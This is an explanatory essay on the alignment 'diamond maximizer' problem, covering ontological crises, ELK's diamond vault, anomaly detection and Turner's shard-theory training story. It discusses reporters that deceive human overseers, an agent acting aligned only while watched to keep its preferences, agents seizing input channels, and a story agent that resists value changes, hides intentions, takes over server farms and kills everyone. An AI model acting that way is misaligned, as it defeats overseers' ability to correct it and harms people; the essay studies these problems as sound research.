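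The two models also match less closely than they appear to. In the new model, a robot that steps right from the middle square always arrives at the fourth. Predicting the same step through the old model gives the fourth square a probability of only 36 percent and the fifth about 50 percent. De Blanc noted that a state translated to the other model and back nearly returns to itself. That is a fair description of the end squares, but the new model's middle square returns to itself only 28 percent of the time. Some loss is unavoidable because four squares cannot represent five positions separately.

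### Objections to the method

De Blanc described the method as ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states, and he said it would be too slow for large ones. He left open what to do when the agent's sensors or motors change, when the two models divide time into steps of different lengths, or when the states are continuous, as the positions of atoms are even in classical physics. A hypercomputer would solve the speed problem but not the others.

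In a LessWrong discussion of Peter de Blanc's paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, one commenter thought it was highly premature to look for specific algorithms while so many philosophical questions about ontologies remained open. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback-Leibler divergence, whose value depends on which distribution one treats as the true one.

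The smaller of Thomas Colthurst's (2013) two objections was that an agent shouldn't need to construct φ from scratch, because the evidence that leads a scientist to adopt a new theory usually shows how it relates to the old one. Special relativity, for instance, came with rules for combining velocities.

Colthurst's larger objection was that U∘φ may not be what the agent wants. Suppose a line has positions 0 to 9, and the utility of each position is its number. The agent then discovers that there are really 100 positions, ten for each old one. If φ maps each new position to the old one that contains it, positions 40 to 49 all have utility 4, so the agent has no reason to move from 41 to 48, but position 50 has utility 5. Colthurst thought the agent should want a smooth slope instead. He proposed giving it preferences about utility functions, such as for smooth or simple ones, and having it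 choose the function it most prefers among those whose average over each group of ten positions equals the old utility.

In the only reply to Colthurst's post, a commenter pointed out that de Blanc's φ is stochastic, so the new utility can change gradually. In the corridor example, if the four old squares have utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones have utilities 0, 1, 1.495, 2 and 3, which rise at every step. But the criterion for choosing φ does not depend on the utility function, so a smooth result isn't guaranteed in other cases. The reply also doesn't answer Colthurst's more general point. If a robot is averse to risking one resource and then discovers another, the map between its models may not determine how cautious it should be with the new one, so the designers have to decide what they would want.

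A further objection is that de Blanc's crisis would never happen to an agent with a fixed prior, meaning a set of hypotheses and starting weights that never changes. Evidence shifts weight among the agent's hypotheses but doesn't make it replace its ontology. If none of the hypotheses fits the world, the agent's predictions get worse, or, like AIXI-atomic, it explains the new physics as a simulation inside the old. Its utility function still applies, so the agent detects no problem, even though the goal no longer refers to what the designers meant.

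De Blanc had partly allowed for this. He suggested that a programmer could specify a family of possible ontologies, write a utility function for one of them, and have it translated to all the others before switching the agent on. The agent would then have a complete utility function and would face no crisis later, as long as the true physics was in the family. If it wasn't, the agent would have the same problem as AIXI-atomic, with a wider range of outer universes to imagine.

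### Multi-level maps

AIXI-atomic can track every atom because it has unlimited computing power and stands outside the world. An agent inside the world is smaller than the world, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) concludes that it therefore cannot store an accurate, detailed model of its surroundings. One carat of diamond contains about 10²² atoms. A realistic agent would need what Arbital calls a multi-level map, which represents the same things in more or less detail depending on the task. It would model an aeroplane's wings as shapes for aerodynamics and as atoms only for chemistry.

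Such a map might make rebinding easier. Suppose the agent has a high-level concept of diamond as a hard, sparkling material, linked to a lower-level description in terms of carbon atoms. When it discovers nuclei, it can keep the concept and redirect the link. One suggestion on LessWrong is that the goal could refer to whatever the sparkling material turns out to be at the lower level. But when Arbital's page was written, nobody had proposed a way to do probability theory with maps of this kind, even with infinite computing power.

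*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) develops a related way to keep most of a goal fixed while part of the model changes. It assumes a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and splits the utility function into one term for each variable, given that variable's direct effects. If someone forces a variable to a certain value, the arrows into it disappear, and only the terms for its direct causes need revising. That would save a great deal of work after a local change, but a theory that replaced atoms with fields could affect nearly every term related to diamond.

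Multi-level maps also make the problem appear earlier. An agent with limited memory will keep looking for more compact ways to represent things. It might start by listing the atoms in each small crystal, then find that it can store the type of lattice, the dimensions and a list of defects instead. Its physics and its beliefs about the crystal haven't changed, but the list of atoms is gone, so code that searches for a 6 followed by four other 6s returns zero. According to Arbital, an agent will probably make discoveries of this sort long before it finds anything beneath quarks. This difficulty doesn't show up in the version of the problem with unlimited computing power, because an agent that can follow every atom never needs a shorter description.

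Designers could forbid the agent from changing the part of its model that represents diamond, which would make it somewhat less efficient, or they could inspect each change and reconnect the goal by hand. According to Arbital, this might work for a limited system that updated its model slowly enough for people to read the changes. It would not work for an agent that rewrote its model faster.

A change of representation is in one respect easier to handle than a change of physics, because the old and new models make the same predictions. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that a concept will survive such a change under certain conditions. Suppose that either of two distant pieces of a single crystal is enough to identify the material, and that once the material is known, one piece reveals nothing more about the other. The material is then called a natural latent. Any other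 model that makes the same predictions about the two pieces, and also accounts for everything they have in common, must contain enough information to work out the material. A real crystal would meet these conditions at best approximately, but the result still holds approximately in that case.

The two models have to agree only about the observations in question, so the theorem can also apply when the physics changes. Atomic and nuclear theories could agree about lumps of crystal on a table and disagree about radium. The fact that a lump is diamond would then carry over from one theory to the other. The theorem guarantees only that the new model contains this information. It does not locate the concept of diamond in that model or decide whether carbon-13 counts.

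## How could diamonds be found inside a model nobody wrote by hand?

An agent can carry its goal over to new physics only if someone had already attached the goal to its old model. The designers of AIXI-atomic could do this because they chose the model's format themselves. Arbital suggests several methods for a model that the agent has learned, but all of them are incomplete.

### Arbital's candidate methods

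The designers could allow only hypotheses written in a readable causal language, whereas AIXI accepts any program. Such a language could still describe any computable sequence of observations. Arbital's example, which it calls unrealistic, is a dynamic Bayesian network, a diagram of variables that change over time, with arrows from causes to effects. "The cause of this image" has a definite meaning in such a network, but not in an arbitrary program. A richer language might also include objects and categories. The designers would hope that the simplest hypothesis that predicted the agent's observations already contained a category for diamond, perhaps number 803,844 on a list they knew how to find.

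But a readable language doesn't guarantee a readable hypothesis. The most natural network might simulate some other program, which simulates the world. The designers could then follow every arrow and learn only how the inner program runs. AIXI-atomic's giant computer was a failure of the same kind.

Even if the model has a category for diamond, someone has to find it. A program could search for a structure, such as things bonded to four similar things. Arbital's longer description specifies a carbon atom without naming its parts, as six things of one kind (electrons) near six of another (protons) and six of a third (neutrons). Running the program again after every change to the model would handle utility rebinding, as long as it kept finding the right thing. But the designers would have to guess how the model represents atoms, and a model that stores only a crystal's lattice type and dimensions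 contains no such pattern. The description also has to be right. The short one would match silicon as well, because silicon atoms bond to four similar atoms in the same arrangement as diamond's. The longer one excludes silicon, but it also excludes carbon-13, which has seven neutrons.

Another method is to show the agent labelled pictures of diamonds and define diamond as whatever causes them. This requires no knowledge of carbon. But a photograph has many causes, including the stone, the lamp and the photographer, so the designers have to specify which one they mean. If several candidates fit, Arbital recommends that the agent ask the programmers rather than pursue a weighted mixture of the candidates.

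The programmers could also inspect the model and point to the diamonds, but they might have to do this again every time the ontology changes. An agent that asks the programmers questions must still be able to recognize the programmers after such a change. Defining their answers as whatever input comes from the keyboard avoids this problem, but then the agent can get the answers it prefers by taking over the keyboard.

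### Christiano's objection to the causal method

Paul Christiano pointed out that an outsider could manipulate any goal that refers to the causes of an agent's observations. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* explains that a distant superintelligence could simulate many AIs with the same experiences as ours. If our agent expects this, it can't tell whether it is the original or a copy. Given a million copies and one original, an agent that considered each equally likely would be almost certain it was a copy. The most probable cause of its diamond pictures would then be whatever the distant superintelligence had chosen. That superintelligence could choose something it wanted more of, and our agent would start producing it.

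The attack doesn't require any signal to travel between our agent and the distant superintelligence, because the harm comes from our agent's own beliefs about that superintelligence. The attack could also be worthwhile for the attacker, since simulating an early AI takes few resources compared with what the attacker could gain by controlling everything that AI might later reach. Arbital lists three conditions under which the attack should work by default. The agent must reason about what causes its observations, expect distant superintelligences to care about our region and foresee its reasoning, and have a goal that depends on its beliefs about its environment.

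Christiano asked Arbital not to name the problem after him, because he thought other people had already seen it and didn't think it was the place to focus for now. One commenter on the page argues that an agent convinced it was in a simulation would keep making false predictions and ought to learn after the hundredth mistake. A reply points out that the superintelligence could actually run the simulations. The belief would then be true of most of the agents that held it, so a safeguard that removes only false beliefs would not help.

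A related worry is that some of the programs AIXI considers contain civilizations that might try to influence its predictions. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* questions whether they could. AIXI's weighting of programs is uncomputable, so the inhabitants of a program could not calculate exactly what they were trying to influence.

Christiano's objection does not apply to the unreflective diamond maximizer because, by stipulation, no other agent models it. In the full problem, the objection applies equally to diamonds defined as the causes of pictures and to programmers defined as the causes of keystrokes.

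### The diamond in the vault

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which restated the problem for systems built by machine learning. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imagined AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. A trained predictor takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video that would follow. The AI searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

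Some of these actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would still look fine, but the predictor could hardly predict it correctly without modeling what had happened in the room. ARC therefore wanted to train a reporter, a second network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" But people can supply the correct answers only in cases they understand.

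Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator finds whatever represents the diamond's location in the predictor and puts it into words. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe. They give the same answers as long as people can tell what happened. When a theft is too clever for anyone to notice, the translator reports it, but the simulator answers that the diamond is safe. If people mislabel even a few training examples, the simulator fits the labels better.

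Christiano and colleagues tried a series of remedies and looked for a counterexample to each. In one remedy, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the other observers, and then labels the results truthfully. A reporter could still pass by simulating an observer who checks for every trick a human could think of, but that reporter would miss tricks no human could think of.

Another option is to favour simple reporters, but this can select the simulator over the translator if the predictor is big enough. The translator may start out simpler, because it needs only a few concepts while the simulator has to contain a whole human picture of the world. But the translator gets more complicated as the predictor's model moves from everyday objects to molecules, then atoms, then fields, while the simulator stays the same size.

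Favouring reporters that use only the early stages of the predictor's computation can still select one that reports what people will believe, even though the simulator normally needs the finished video to do this. For example, a thief might tamper with the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond. Once the thief controls the camera, what people will believe is settled, but the theft is still undecided. A reporter that answers at that point saves computation but misses the theft.

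Another idea resembles Arbital's structural search. The designers would specify only that diamond is some configuration of quarks and that it is rare, hard, sparkly and found in the Earth's mantle. A program would then look for any function of the predictor's state that fits these facts. But "what people would call diamond" also fits them, so the designers would still need a way to exclude it. According to Christiano and colleagues, a similar counterexample defeats de Blanc's method of matching an old model to a new one.

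They asked for correct answers only in clear cases, such as the theft of the diamond by swapping it for a fake. This leaves out borderline questions, such as whether replacing its carbon atoms one at a time over many years is theft, or whether carbon-14 counts.

Even a perfect reporter would not be a diamond maximizer, because a system can answer questions about diamond accurately while pursuing some other goal. A designer would still have to make the answers govern the agent's choices, by having it search for plans that the reporter rates highly or by using the answers as rewards in training. The designer would also have to change the question from whether one diamond is still in a room to how much diamond there will be in futures unlike anything in the training data.

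### Learning from easy cases

There is an argument that a reliable automatic method of this kind would be suspiciously powerful. Suppose the method learns from a narrow set of easy cases, never answers yes when the truth is no, and correctly answers yes in at least one case outside the set. One can then add that case to the training data and run the method again. If every round gains at least one case, the process stops only when it has covered every case.

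Some of those cases seem to require knowledge of what people value. For example, a surgical robot could turn a dog into its exact mirror image. Every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve, because its body could not use the molecules in ordinary food. A mirror-image diamond, however, would be as good as the original. An automatic method trained only on simple factual questions would have to treat the two cases differently, and it is not obvious where it would get the information to do so.

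The argument does not prove impossibility, and its proponents found no formal contradiction. Its weak point is the assumption that every round gains a case, which is plausible for questions with clear answers but not when the meaning of the question is in doubt. A reporter could answer "ambiguous" in those cases, and a planner could avoid them. The reporter would still need to recognize which cases were ambiguous, and the dog example suggests this could be hard. Diamond is an easier subject, because a planner could make only ordinary crystals and lose very little.

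### Gliders in the Game of Life

ARC later tried to identify an object by the reason for a correlation. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through an example in a simple artificial world, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five switched-on cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps.

The scientists in the example don't know the rules and have never seen the grid. They have two sensors, A and B, placed 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its own cell is alive, which happens on 0.1 percent of steps. On 0.01 percent of steps, A fires and B fires exactly 100 steps later. That is a hundred times the 0.0001 percent expected if the sensors were independent. The scientists guess that something travels from A to B and call it a glider.

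The scientists then train a model to generate realistic sensor readings. Suppose the model fills a grid at random, with 10 percent of cells alive, and applies the rules for 1,000 steps. The scientists look for an argument that explains why the model produces the correlation. If they assume that every cell is independent, they would expect no correlation. A better argument is that the five cells of a glider sometimes appear by chance, the path ahead of them is often empty, and the glider then passes through both sensors 100 steps apart. This gives a rate of about 0.004 percent, which is less than half the true figure but 40 times what coincidence would produce.

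The scientists can also use the argument as a detector. When both sensors fire in a new case, they check whether five such cells appeared and whether their path was clear. They could automate this check without understanding what a glider is.

Other patterns might occasionally set off both sensors too, such as ARC's example of the acorn, a small pattern that grows as it spreads. Suppose gliders account for 99.99 percent of the correlation and acorns for the rest. The scientists can flag a new case as suspicious if any argument explains at least 99.9 percent of the correlation in the training data without covering that case. An argument that leaves out acorns meets this test, so the detector flags acorns. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies the idea to the vault, to separate videos in which the diamond stays from those in which it only appears to.

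The example shows that someone can pick out a hidden object from its effects on sensors without knowing what it is made of. But the method may reject real gliders that come from a glider gun, a pattern that produces a stream of them, because the original argument only covers gliders that form by chance at the start. ARC wanted to fix this by pointing to the latest common cause of the two signals, which would be the glider itself and not whatever made it, but was unsure whether this would work.

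The detector might also flag every new case, because each has some feature that was rare in training, and one can always restrict the argument to cases without that feature. ARC hoped that a precise theory of such arguments would rule this out, but it did not yet have one.

A diamond maximizer would make nearly all its diamond by new processes, so rejecting diamond with an unusual origin would be a serious fault. Yudkowsky's definition counts any suitably bonded carbon, whatever its history. ARC accepted that its method would not count an atom-for-atom copy of a strawberry as a strawberry, because the copy's colour, seeds and flavour would go together for an unusual reason. Diamond may be easier than strawberries, since its hardness and the way it bends light both follow from the crystal structure, however the crystal formed. A method that could find the latest common cause of these properties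 might therefore identify the structure.

ARC has since revised its plans and now hopes to detect structure as training adds it to a model, and to use that structure to estimate how the model will behave. In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who had returned to ARC wrote that the organization had much clearer answers to most of the questions about its approach than a year earlier.

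### What a capable agent must have learned

These methods need a model of the world that they can search, but some trained agents turn observations into actions without a separate component that makes predictions. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that such an agent must still have learned a model of the world if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals (*General agents contain world models*, 2025, also known as *General agents need world models*).

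The theorem concerns a world with finitely many states, in which the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. The goals are sequences of up to n steps. The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but for every goal its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to some other state. Anyone who can observe which actions the agent chooses for different goals can then estimate P with an error of at most

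√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, the agent chooses between pairs of incompatible goals. Suppose a lever works with some unknown probability, and the agent can aim for it to work either at most k times in 100 pulls or more than k times. A competent agent aims for whichever is more likely. If its choice changes when k reaches about 70, we can infer that the lever works about 70 percent of the time without looking inside the agent.

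If an event has an even chance of happening and goals take up to 201 steps, a perfect agent reveals the event's probability to within 0.05, and an agent that succeeds half as often reveals it to within about 0.07. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If the probability is one in a thousand, the error can be 0.003, or three times the probability, so the agent may have learned nothing about that event.

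Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents mastered longer goals. They also proved that an agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that see only part of their world.

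The procedure produces a table of probabilities, such as a 0.3 chance that action 2 in state 7 leads to state 12. It takes the list of states as given and doesn't identify which of them contain diamond. If the states are webcam images, the table predicts images. If they are arrangements of atoms, someone has already supplied the ontology that the diamond problem requires. The table also describes how the world behaves, which may differ from the model the agent uses to choose actions, so even a fully labelled table would not show where the agent represents diamond.

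### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The search would be easier if learned models tended to contain the same concepts people use. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many different learners form the same concepts because those concepts summarize the world efficiently. Wentworth and Lorell give an informal argument for this. A learner with limited capacity that has to predict one part of a crystal from another should keep only the information the two parts share. A learner that can't rely on any single observation should use information that appears in many places. Both learners would therefore tend to represent what kind of material the crystal is.

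Most of the recent evidence comes from comparing neural networks. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that more capable networks represent things in increasingly similar ways, even when some learn from images and others from text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but adds that researchers don't agree on what the networks are converging to.

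In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the similarity between networks could be due to chance. They compared the similarity scores with scores after random shuffling and found that larger networks tend to score higher even without real agreement. Correcting for this removed most of the growth in overall similarity, according to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). But larger networks still agreed more about which items are close neighbours. For instance, two networks might both place diamond near quartz but disagree about how near. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can remove the overall trend, so wider convergence remains an open question.

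Some of the similarity may not come from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 versus 0.612 on a common measure of overall similarity. The paper attributes much of the convergence to shared architecture and finds it mainly in the stages that process the input. This is the strongest evidence against treating high similarity as a sign of a shared picture of reality, though it doesn't bear directly on the agreement about neighbours.

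Agreement about neighbours might also reflect which words often occur together. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that related concepts formed clear clusters in three of four models, but synonyms did so in only one. A model could place "diamond" near "ring" because people often mention them together, which would help little in finding crystals of carbon.

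The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the hypothesis, that models share many associations and perhaps some concepts. This isn't enough for a diamond maximizer, because models can share the wrong concept. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity between models doesn't settle what their representations are about. Two models could both have an internal state that activates for diamonds and for convincing fakes, and comparing the models wouldn't show whether that state represents diamond or anything that looks like diamond. The paper recommends studying how the rest of the system uses a representation, which here would mean checking whether the model makes different predictions about a diamond and a fake.

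## How might ordinary training produce an AI that makes diamonds?

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning, in which trainers reward some actions and penalize others, could connect an AI's concept of diamonds to its decisions. His approach uses techniques he called "extremely boring" and doesn't require anyone to find that concept inside the AI.

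Turner's aim is more modest than Yudkowsky's. He wanted an AI that makes a great many diamonds and protects its production from rival AIs, even if it also cares about other things. He added a note clarifying this in December 2022. He thought it would be extremely hard, and "anti-natural", to produce an agent that reflected on its motives and settled on optimizing a single quantity. For human values, the equivalent would be an AI that really helps people, among other goals, rather than a perfect maximizer of those values.

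Turner wrote the proposal as a training story, a step-by-step account of how a training process would produce an AI with the intended motives. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, devised the format. Turner made up many of the details and expected many of them to be wrong, but he claimed that nothing fundamental seemed to block a story of this general kind. He thought language models were a more likely route to human-level AI than the robot in his story, but he was more comfortable reasoning about reinforcement learning.

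### Shards and rewards

A shard, in Turner's terms, is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. He and Quintin Pope developed shard theory in 2022, at first to explain human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner was then a postdoc, gives the example of someone who tells a joke and sees a friend smile. The smile activates the person's reward centre, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as the decision to tell the joke. If this happens often enough, it produces a lasting influence towards spending time with friends.

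On this view, a person's behaviour comes from many such influences acting together. To predict how someone will act on seeing their mother again, Turner would ask how the last visit went and whether the person is shy or tired, rather than work out the best action for some fixed goal in life. He often describes shards as "bidding" for actions, by which he means that each active shard makes some actions more likely and others less likely.

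The story also assumes that a trained agent doesn't automatically pursue reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. At that moment the robot's network is processing trash and bins, so the reward strengthens the parts that recognize trash and pick it up. If the robot later learned what the button does, it would have no particular motive to seize the button, because no earlier reward had strengthened an interest in it. Turner has compared a reward to a learning rate set separately for each piece of data, which controls how much the network changes and in which direction. Rewarding a robot for approaching diamonds could therefore produce an interest in diamonds.

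### Pretraining and imitation

Training begins with self-supervised learning, in which a network learns to predict some parts of its data from others, such as the next frame of a video. Turner imagines a very large future model that learns this way from several kinds of data, which gives the agent its world model. He expects the model to contain a concept of diamond if the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, and he includes more material about diamonds than usual to make this more likely.

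The trainers then add a memory that carries information forward in time and outputs that control a robot's movements. The network learns to copy recordings of people acting in a simulation, and the trainers then transfer the network to a real robot. In some of the recordings, people walk towards diamonds because they want the diamonds.

After learning to imitate these recordings, the robot will sometimes walk up to a diamond before it has received any reward, which gives the trainers something to reward. The people in the recordings also used their own concept of diamond to decide where to go, so a network trained to predict their movements is more likely to form that concept. Turner expects imitation to need relatively few recordings because the network has already learned a good deal about the world.

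### The first rewards for approaching diamonds

The trainers now put diamonds where the robot can see them and reward it for approaching. They use a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the network to make rewarded actions more likely in similar situations and penalized actions less likely. Turner's central idea is that the adjustment will mostly build on concepts the network already has. A network that already represents "there is a diamond nearby" needs only a small change to act on it.

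A toy agent shows how this works. Suppose it can either approach or stay put, and that each concept in its world model has an adjustable link to the action of approaching. The agent multiplies each concept's activation by the weight of its link and adds up the results. A total of 0 gives an even chance of approaching, and a higher total gives a higher chance. When the agent approaches and receives a reward R, the simplest policy-gradient rule changes the weight w of each link by

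Δw = α · R · (1 − p) · f

where p was the probability of approaching, f is the activation of the concept, and α sets the size of the steps.

Let α be 1, and let the agent have three concepts, "diamond", "shiny" and "small", whose links all start with a weight of 0. A diamond activates all three at strength 1. The agent approaches it and gets a reward of 1, so each weight rises by 0.5. The chance of approaching the next diamond rises from 50 to 82 percent. An inactive concept, such as "chair", has f = 0, so its link doesn't change. A concept the network doesn't have has no link to strengthen, and training would first have to build the concept.

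The trainers could also put a label reading "diamond" under the stone, an idea Turner credits to Charles Foster. If the label made the network's diamond concept more active, f in the formula would be larger for that concept, and each reward would strengthen its link more.

Real networks have far more parameters and no neat list of concepts. To argue that they would behave similarly, Turner relies on theoretical work about how the direction of an update relates to changes in behaviour. That work suggests that networks are faster to learn things that resemble what they have already learned. He wrote that updates "probably" follow simple functions of existing concepts, and he didn't test this on a robot or a simulated agent.

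### Contrast cases

After its first reward, the toy agent is as inclined to approach shiny things and small things as it is to approach diamonds. Shininess and smallness are proxies, features that accompanied the intended goal in training but are not the goal. To weaken their influence, Turner would replace the diamond with other objects and penalize the robot for approaching them. He gave six example cases, and the last column of the table lists some simple rules that each case counts against.

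| What the robot sees | Result of approaching | Rules that lose reward |
|---|---|---|
| A diamond | Reward | None |
| A sapphire | Penalty | "Approach gems", "approach shiny things", "approach small things" |
| Nothing | No reward | None, but "always walk forward" gains nothing |
| Five chairs | Penalty | "Approach any object" |
| A white shiny object that isn't a diamond | Penalty | "Approach shiny things", "approach white things" |
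| A small object that isn't a diamond | Penalty | "Approach small things" |

Suppose each reward is +1, each penalty is −1, the white shiny object is large, and the small object is dull. An agent that followed the rule "approach any object" in all six cases would collect one reward and four penalties, for a score of −3. "Approach shiny things" and "approach small things" would each score −1, and "approach gems" would score 0. Only "approach diamonds" would earn a positive score, +1.

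The toy agent's weights change in the same way. After its reward for the diamond, it approaches the sapphire, the white shiny object and the small one, in that order, and receives a penalty of 1 each time. The links from "shiny" and "small" both fall from 0.5 to about −0.21. The link from "diamond" stays at 0.5, because none of the penalized objects activated that concept. More diamonds will raise all three links again, but further contrast cases will keep lowering the links from "shiny" and "small".

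These six cases don't rule out every proxy. If the sapphire is blue, for example, an AI that approaches colourless gems would score as well as one that approaches diamonds. To rule out such proxies, Turner would look inside the network to see which features a diamond activates, then change the scenes until only the diamond feature separated the rewarded cases from the penalized ones. In a comment, he guessed that this stage would take between 50 and 1,000 trials.

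He doesn't think the trainers have to be perfect. If they mistakenly reward the robot when it is near a wall, they will slightly strengthen some irrelevant habit, such as turning around near walls. He expects more mistakes to produce a weaker diamond shard, with a sharp failure only when the shard becomes too weak to influence the agent's planning. The diamond shard has to be strong, but other shards can exist beside it. Critics have argued that some labelling errors are much more dangerous than he expects.

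The timing of this stage matters because an agent that understood its training could go on preferring shiny things but approach only diamonds while the trainers were watching, to keep them from changing its preference. Turner assumes that the agent doesn't yet know about the training process and can't carry out a plan with many steps. Its behaviour would then reflect its actual tendencies, and the rewards would change those tendencies directly.

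### Why Turner thinks no definition is needed

The trainers never define diamond. Turner summarizes what the robot has learned as "if diamond nearby, then approach", where "diamond" refers to the concept in the robot's own world model. The more strongly an object activates that concept, the more it attracts the robot, so the robot prefers typical diamonds to doubtful cases. If the same shard still governs the agent once it is much more intelligent, Turner expects the agent to steer towards futures that contain typical diamonds.

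He points out that some people come to want diamonds although nobody told them what purity or arrangement of atoms makes something a diamond. Their brains didn't need an exact definition or perfectly accurate rewards, so he infers that there must be some way to give an agent the same interest without either.

This makes questions about carbon-13 or BC8 less pressing, but the agent's idea of a typical diamond might differ from a chemist's. One commenter on the post expected the agent to prefer cut and polished stones to giant slabs of pure diamond, since the people who trained it would think of diamonds as jewels. Cutting and polishing would waste carbon and effort by Yudkowsky's definition, but Turner's aim would still be met if the agent made a lot of diamonds.

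### Harder tasks

The trainers next give the robot increasingly difficult tasks. It first walks to a diamond, then wins simulated games of chess, solves harder and harder real-world mazes, and so on. Each completed task brings it near a diamond and earns a reward. The trainers never reset the robot between tasks, and self-supervised learning continues throughout, so its world model keeps improving.

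Turner expects this curriculum to strengthen the diamond shard the most. When the robot solves a maze because it expects a diamond at the end, the reward strengthens its interest in diamonds as well as its skill at mazes. After 100 mazes and 100 games of chess, the rewards have strengthened maze-solving and chess at most 100 times each, but they could have strengthened the diamond shard 200 times. The robot may also start to enjoy games for their own sake, as it does in the story. Turner's agent can have such side interests and still make diamonds.

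He expects the parts of the diamond shard that pursue diamonds most aggressively to become dominant, because they earn the most rewards. The trainers encourage this with lotteries. They penalize the robot for taking two diamonds for certain and reward it for taking a 50 percent chance of five, which yields 2.5 diamonds on average. An agent that only wanted to have some diamonds would take the sure option, so the lotteries push the robot towards the larger expected number, at least in similar choices.

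None of the tasks involves making a diamond. When a commenter pointed this out, Turner agreed and said that trainers could add diamond synthesis to the curriculum. But he thought the agent would probably start making diamonds anyway once it wanted to acquire as many as possible. He compared this to his own wish to see humanity build swarms of solar collectors around the Sun, even though nobody ever rewarded him for building one.

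By this stage, the agent can draft a plan, use its world model to predict the consequences, and revise the plan if the diamond shard favours a different outcome. This lets it pursue diamonds in ways the trainers never rewarded.

### Why the diamond concept should persist

As the world model improves, the agent will form new concepts, and some may be very unlike human ones. Turner calls these "alien". One of them could replace "diamond" in guiding the agent's decisions. Turner argues that this is unlikely because the diamond concept already leads the agent to rewards. Each reward reinforces that concept, which leaves little reinforcement for a competing one.

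The toy formula shows why, because its factor (1 − p) shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable. When the agent had an even chance of approaching a diamond, a reward raised each active link by 0.5. Once it approaches diamonds 99 percent of the time, a reward raises each active link by only 0.01. If a new concept appeared at that point, each diamond reward would strengthen its links only a fiftieth as much as when the chance was even. Turner says the diamond concept has "job security", and machine-learning researchers call this effect gradient starvation.

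AIXI-atomic's diamond-counting code never changed, but Turner's agent keeps receiving rewards near real diamonds while it learns, so the connection between its diamond concept and its decisions can adjust as its model of the world changes. This works only while the agent keeps encountering diamonds in training. Turner expects that once the agent is intelligent enough to understand its own motives, it will deliberately preserve the concept, because losing it would lead to fewer diamonds.

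### Awareness of training and protection of values

Unlike in the first stage of pretraining, the agent's actions now affect the data it sees next, so it has to predict its own behaviour to predict what the robot will observe. Turner compares this to a man who wants pretzels only when he is near a bag of them. If he doesn't know this about himself, he will wrongly predict that he can walk past the bag and leave the house without eating any. By learning to predict itself, the agent learns which of its shards become active in which situations, and later how training changes them.

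This is the beginning of reflection, an agent's reasoning about its own motives. If the agent mainly wants diamonds, it will reject plans that would make it care less about them, because it will predict that those plans lead to fewer diamonds. Further training might also strengthen other shards. The story's agent has learned to seek power, because power was useful in many tasks, and it has weaker interests in reward and human approval. The diamond shard could lose influence if further updates kept strengthening the interest in power, if new situations made that interest more active, or if another shard suddenly led the agent to rewrite itself in that shard's favour.

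The agent therefore has an alignment problem of its own, but Turner thinks it has advantages that human designers lack. It can read and edit its own parameters, keep backups, and test each change on a copy of itself. A successor would be a modified version of the same network, so its design would be familiar. The agent could cancel an update it didn't understand or return to an earlier version after an unwanted change. Its trainers could also warn it about a danger it might have overlooked.

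The agent hides its intentions until it can take over the world's server farms, and it kills everyone. Turner allows this because the exercise only tests whether an AI ends up making diamonds.

### The bargain among shards

Even then, the agent has several interests that sometimes conflict. The diamond shard has parts that favour acquiring diamonds, making them, being near them and looking at them. For example, the agent might stop to look at nearby diamonds and miss a brief opportunity to acquire 100 more elsewhere. Acquiring the 100 first and looking at the nearby ones afterwards would have served both interests better.

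Turner expects the agent to find many improvements of this kind and rewrite itself to act on them. This "values handshake" among the shards, as he calls it, turns their situational influences into one stable utility function that applies everywhere. Acquiring diamonds has the most weight in that function because the earlier rewards and lotteries strengthened it most. But power, games and other interests keep some weight, so the agent makes an enormous number of diamonds without being a pure diamond maximizer.

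### Five open questions

Turner listed the main things he didn't know, and said the list wasn't complete:

1. Is shard theory broadly right about AI? He thought so, but he left the answer to experiments, especially ones that look inside networks. Human beings are his main evidence, and AI systems may learn differently.
2. How can trainers make sure that the diamond concept forms?
3. How can they make sure that a diamond shard forms around it?
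4. How can the shard come to apply widely and connect to the agent's model of itself, so that other shards don't remove it?
5. How can the agent's values survive a sudden change in how it understands itself? An agent that thinks it is a robot might discover that it is really a program running on many servers, and it is unclear what "being near diamonds" would then mean.

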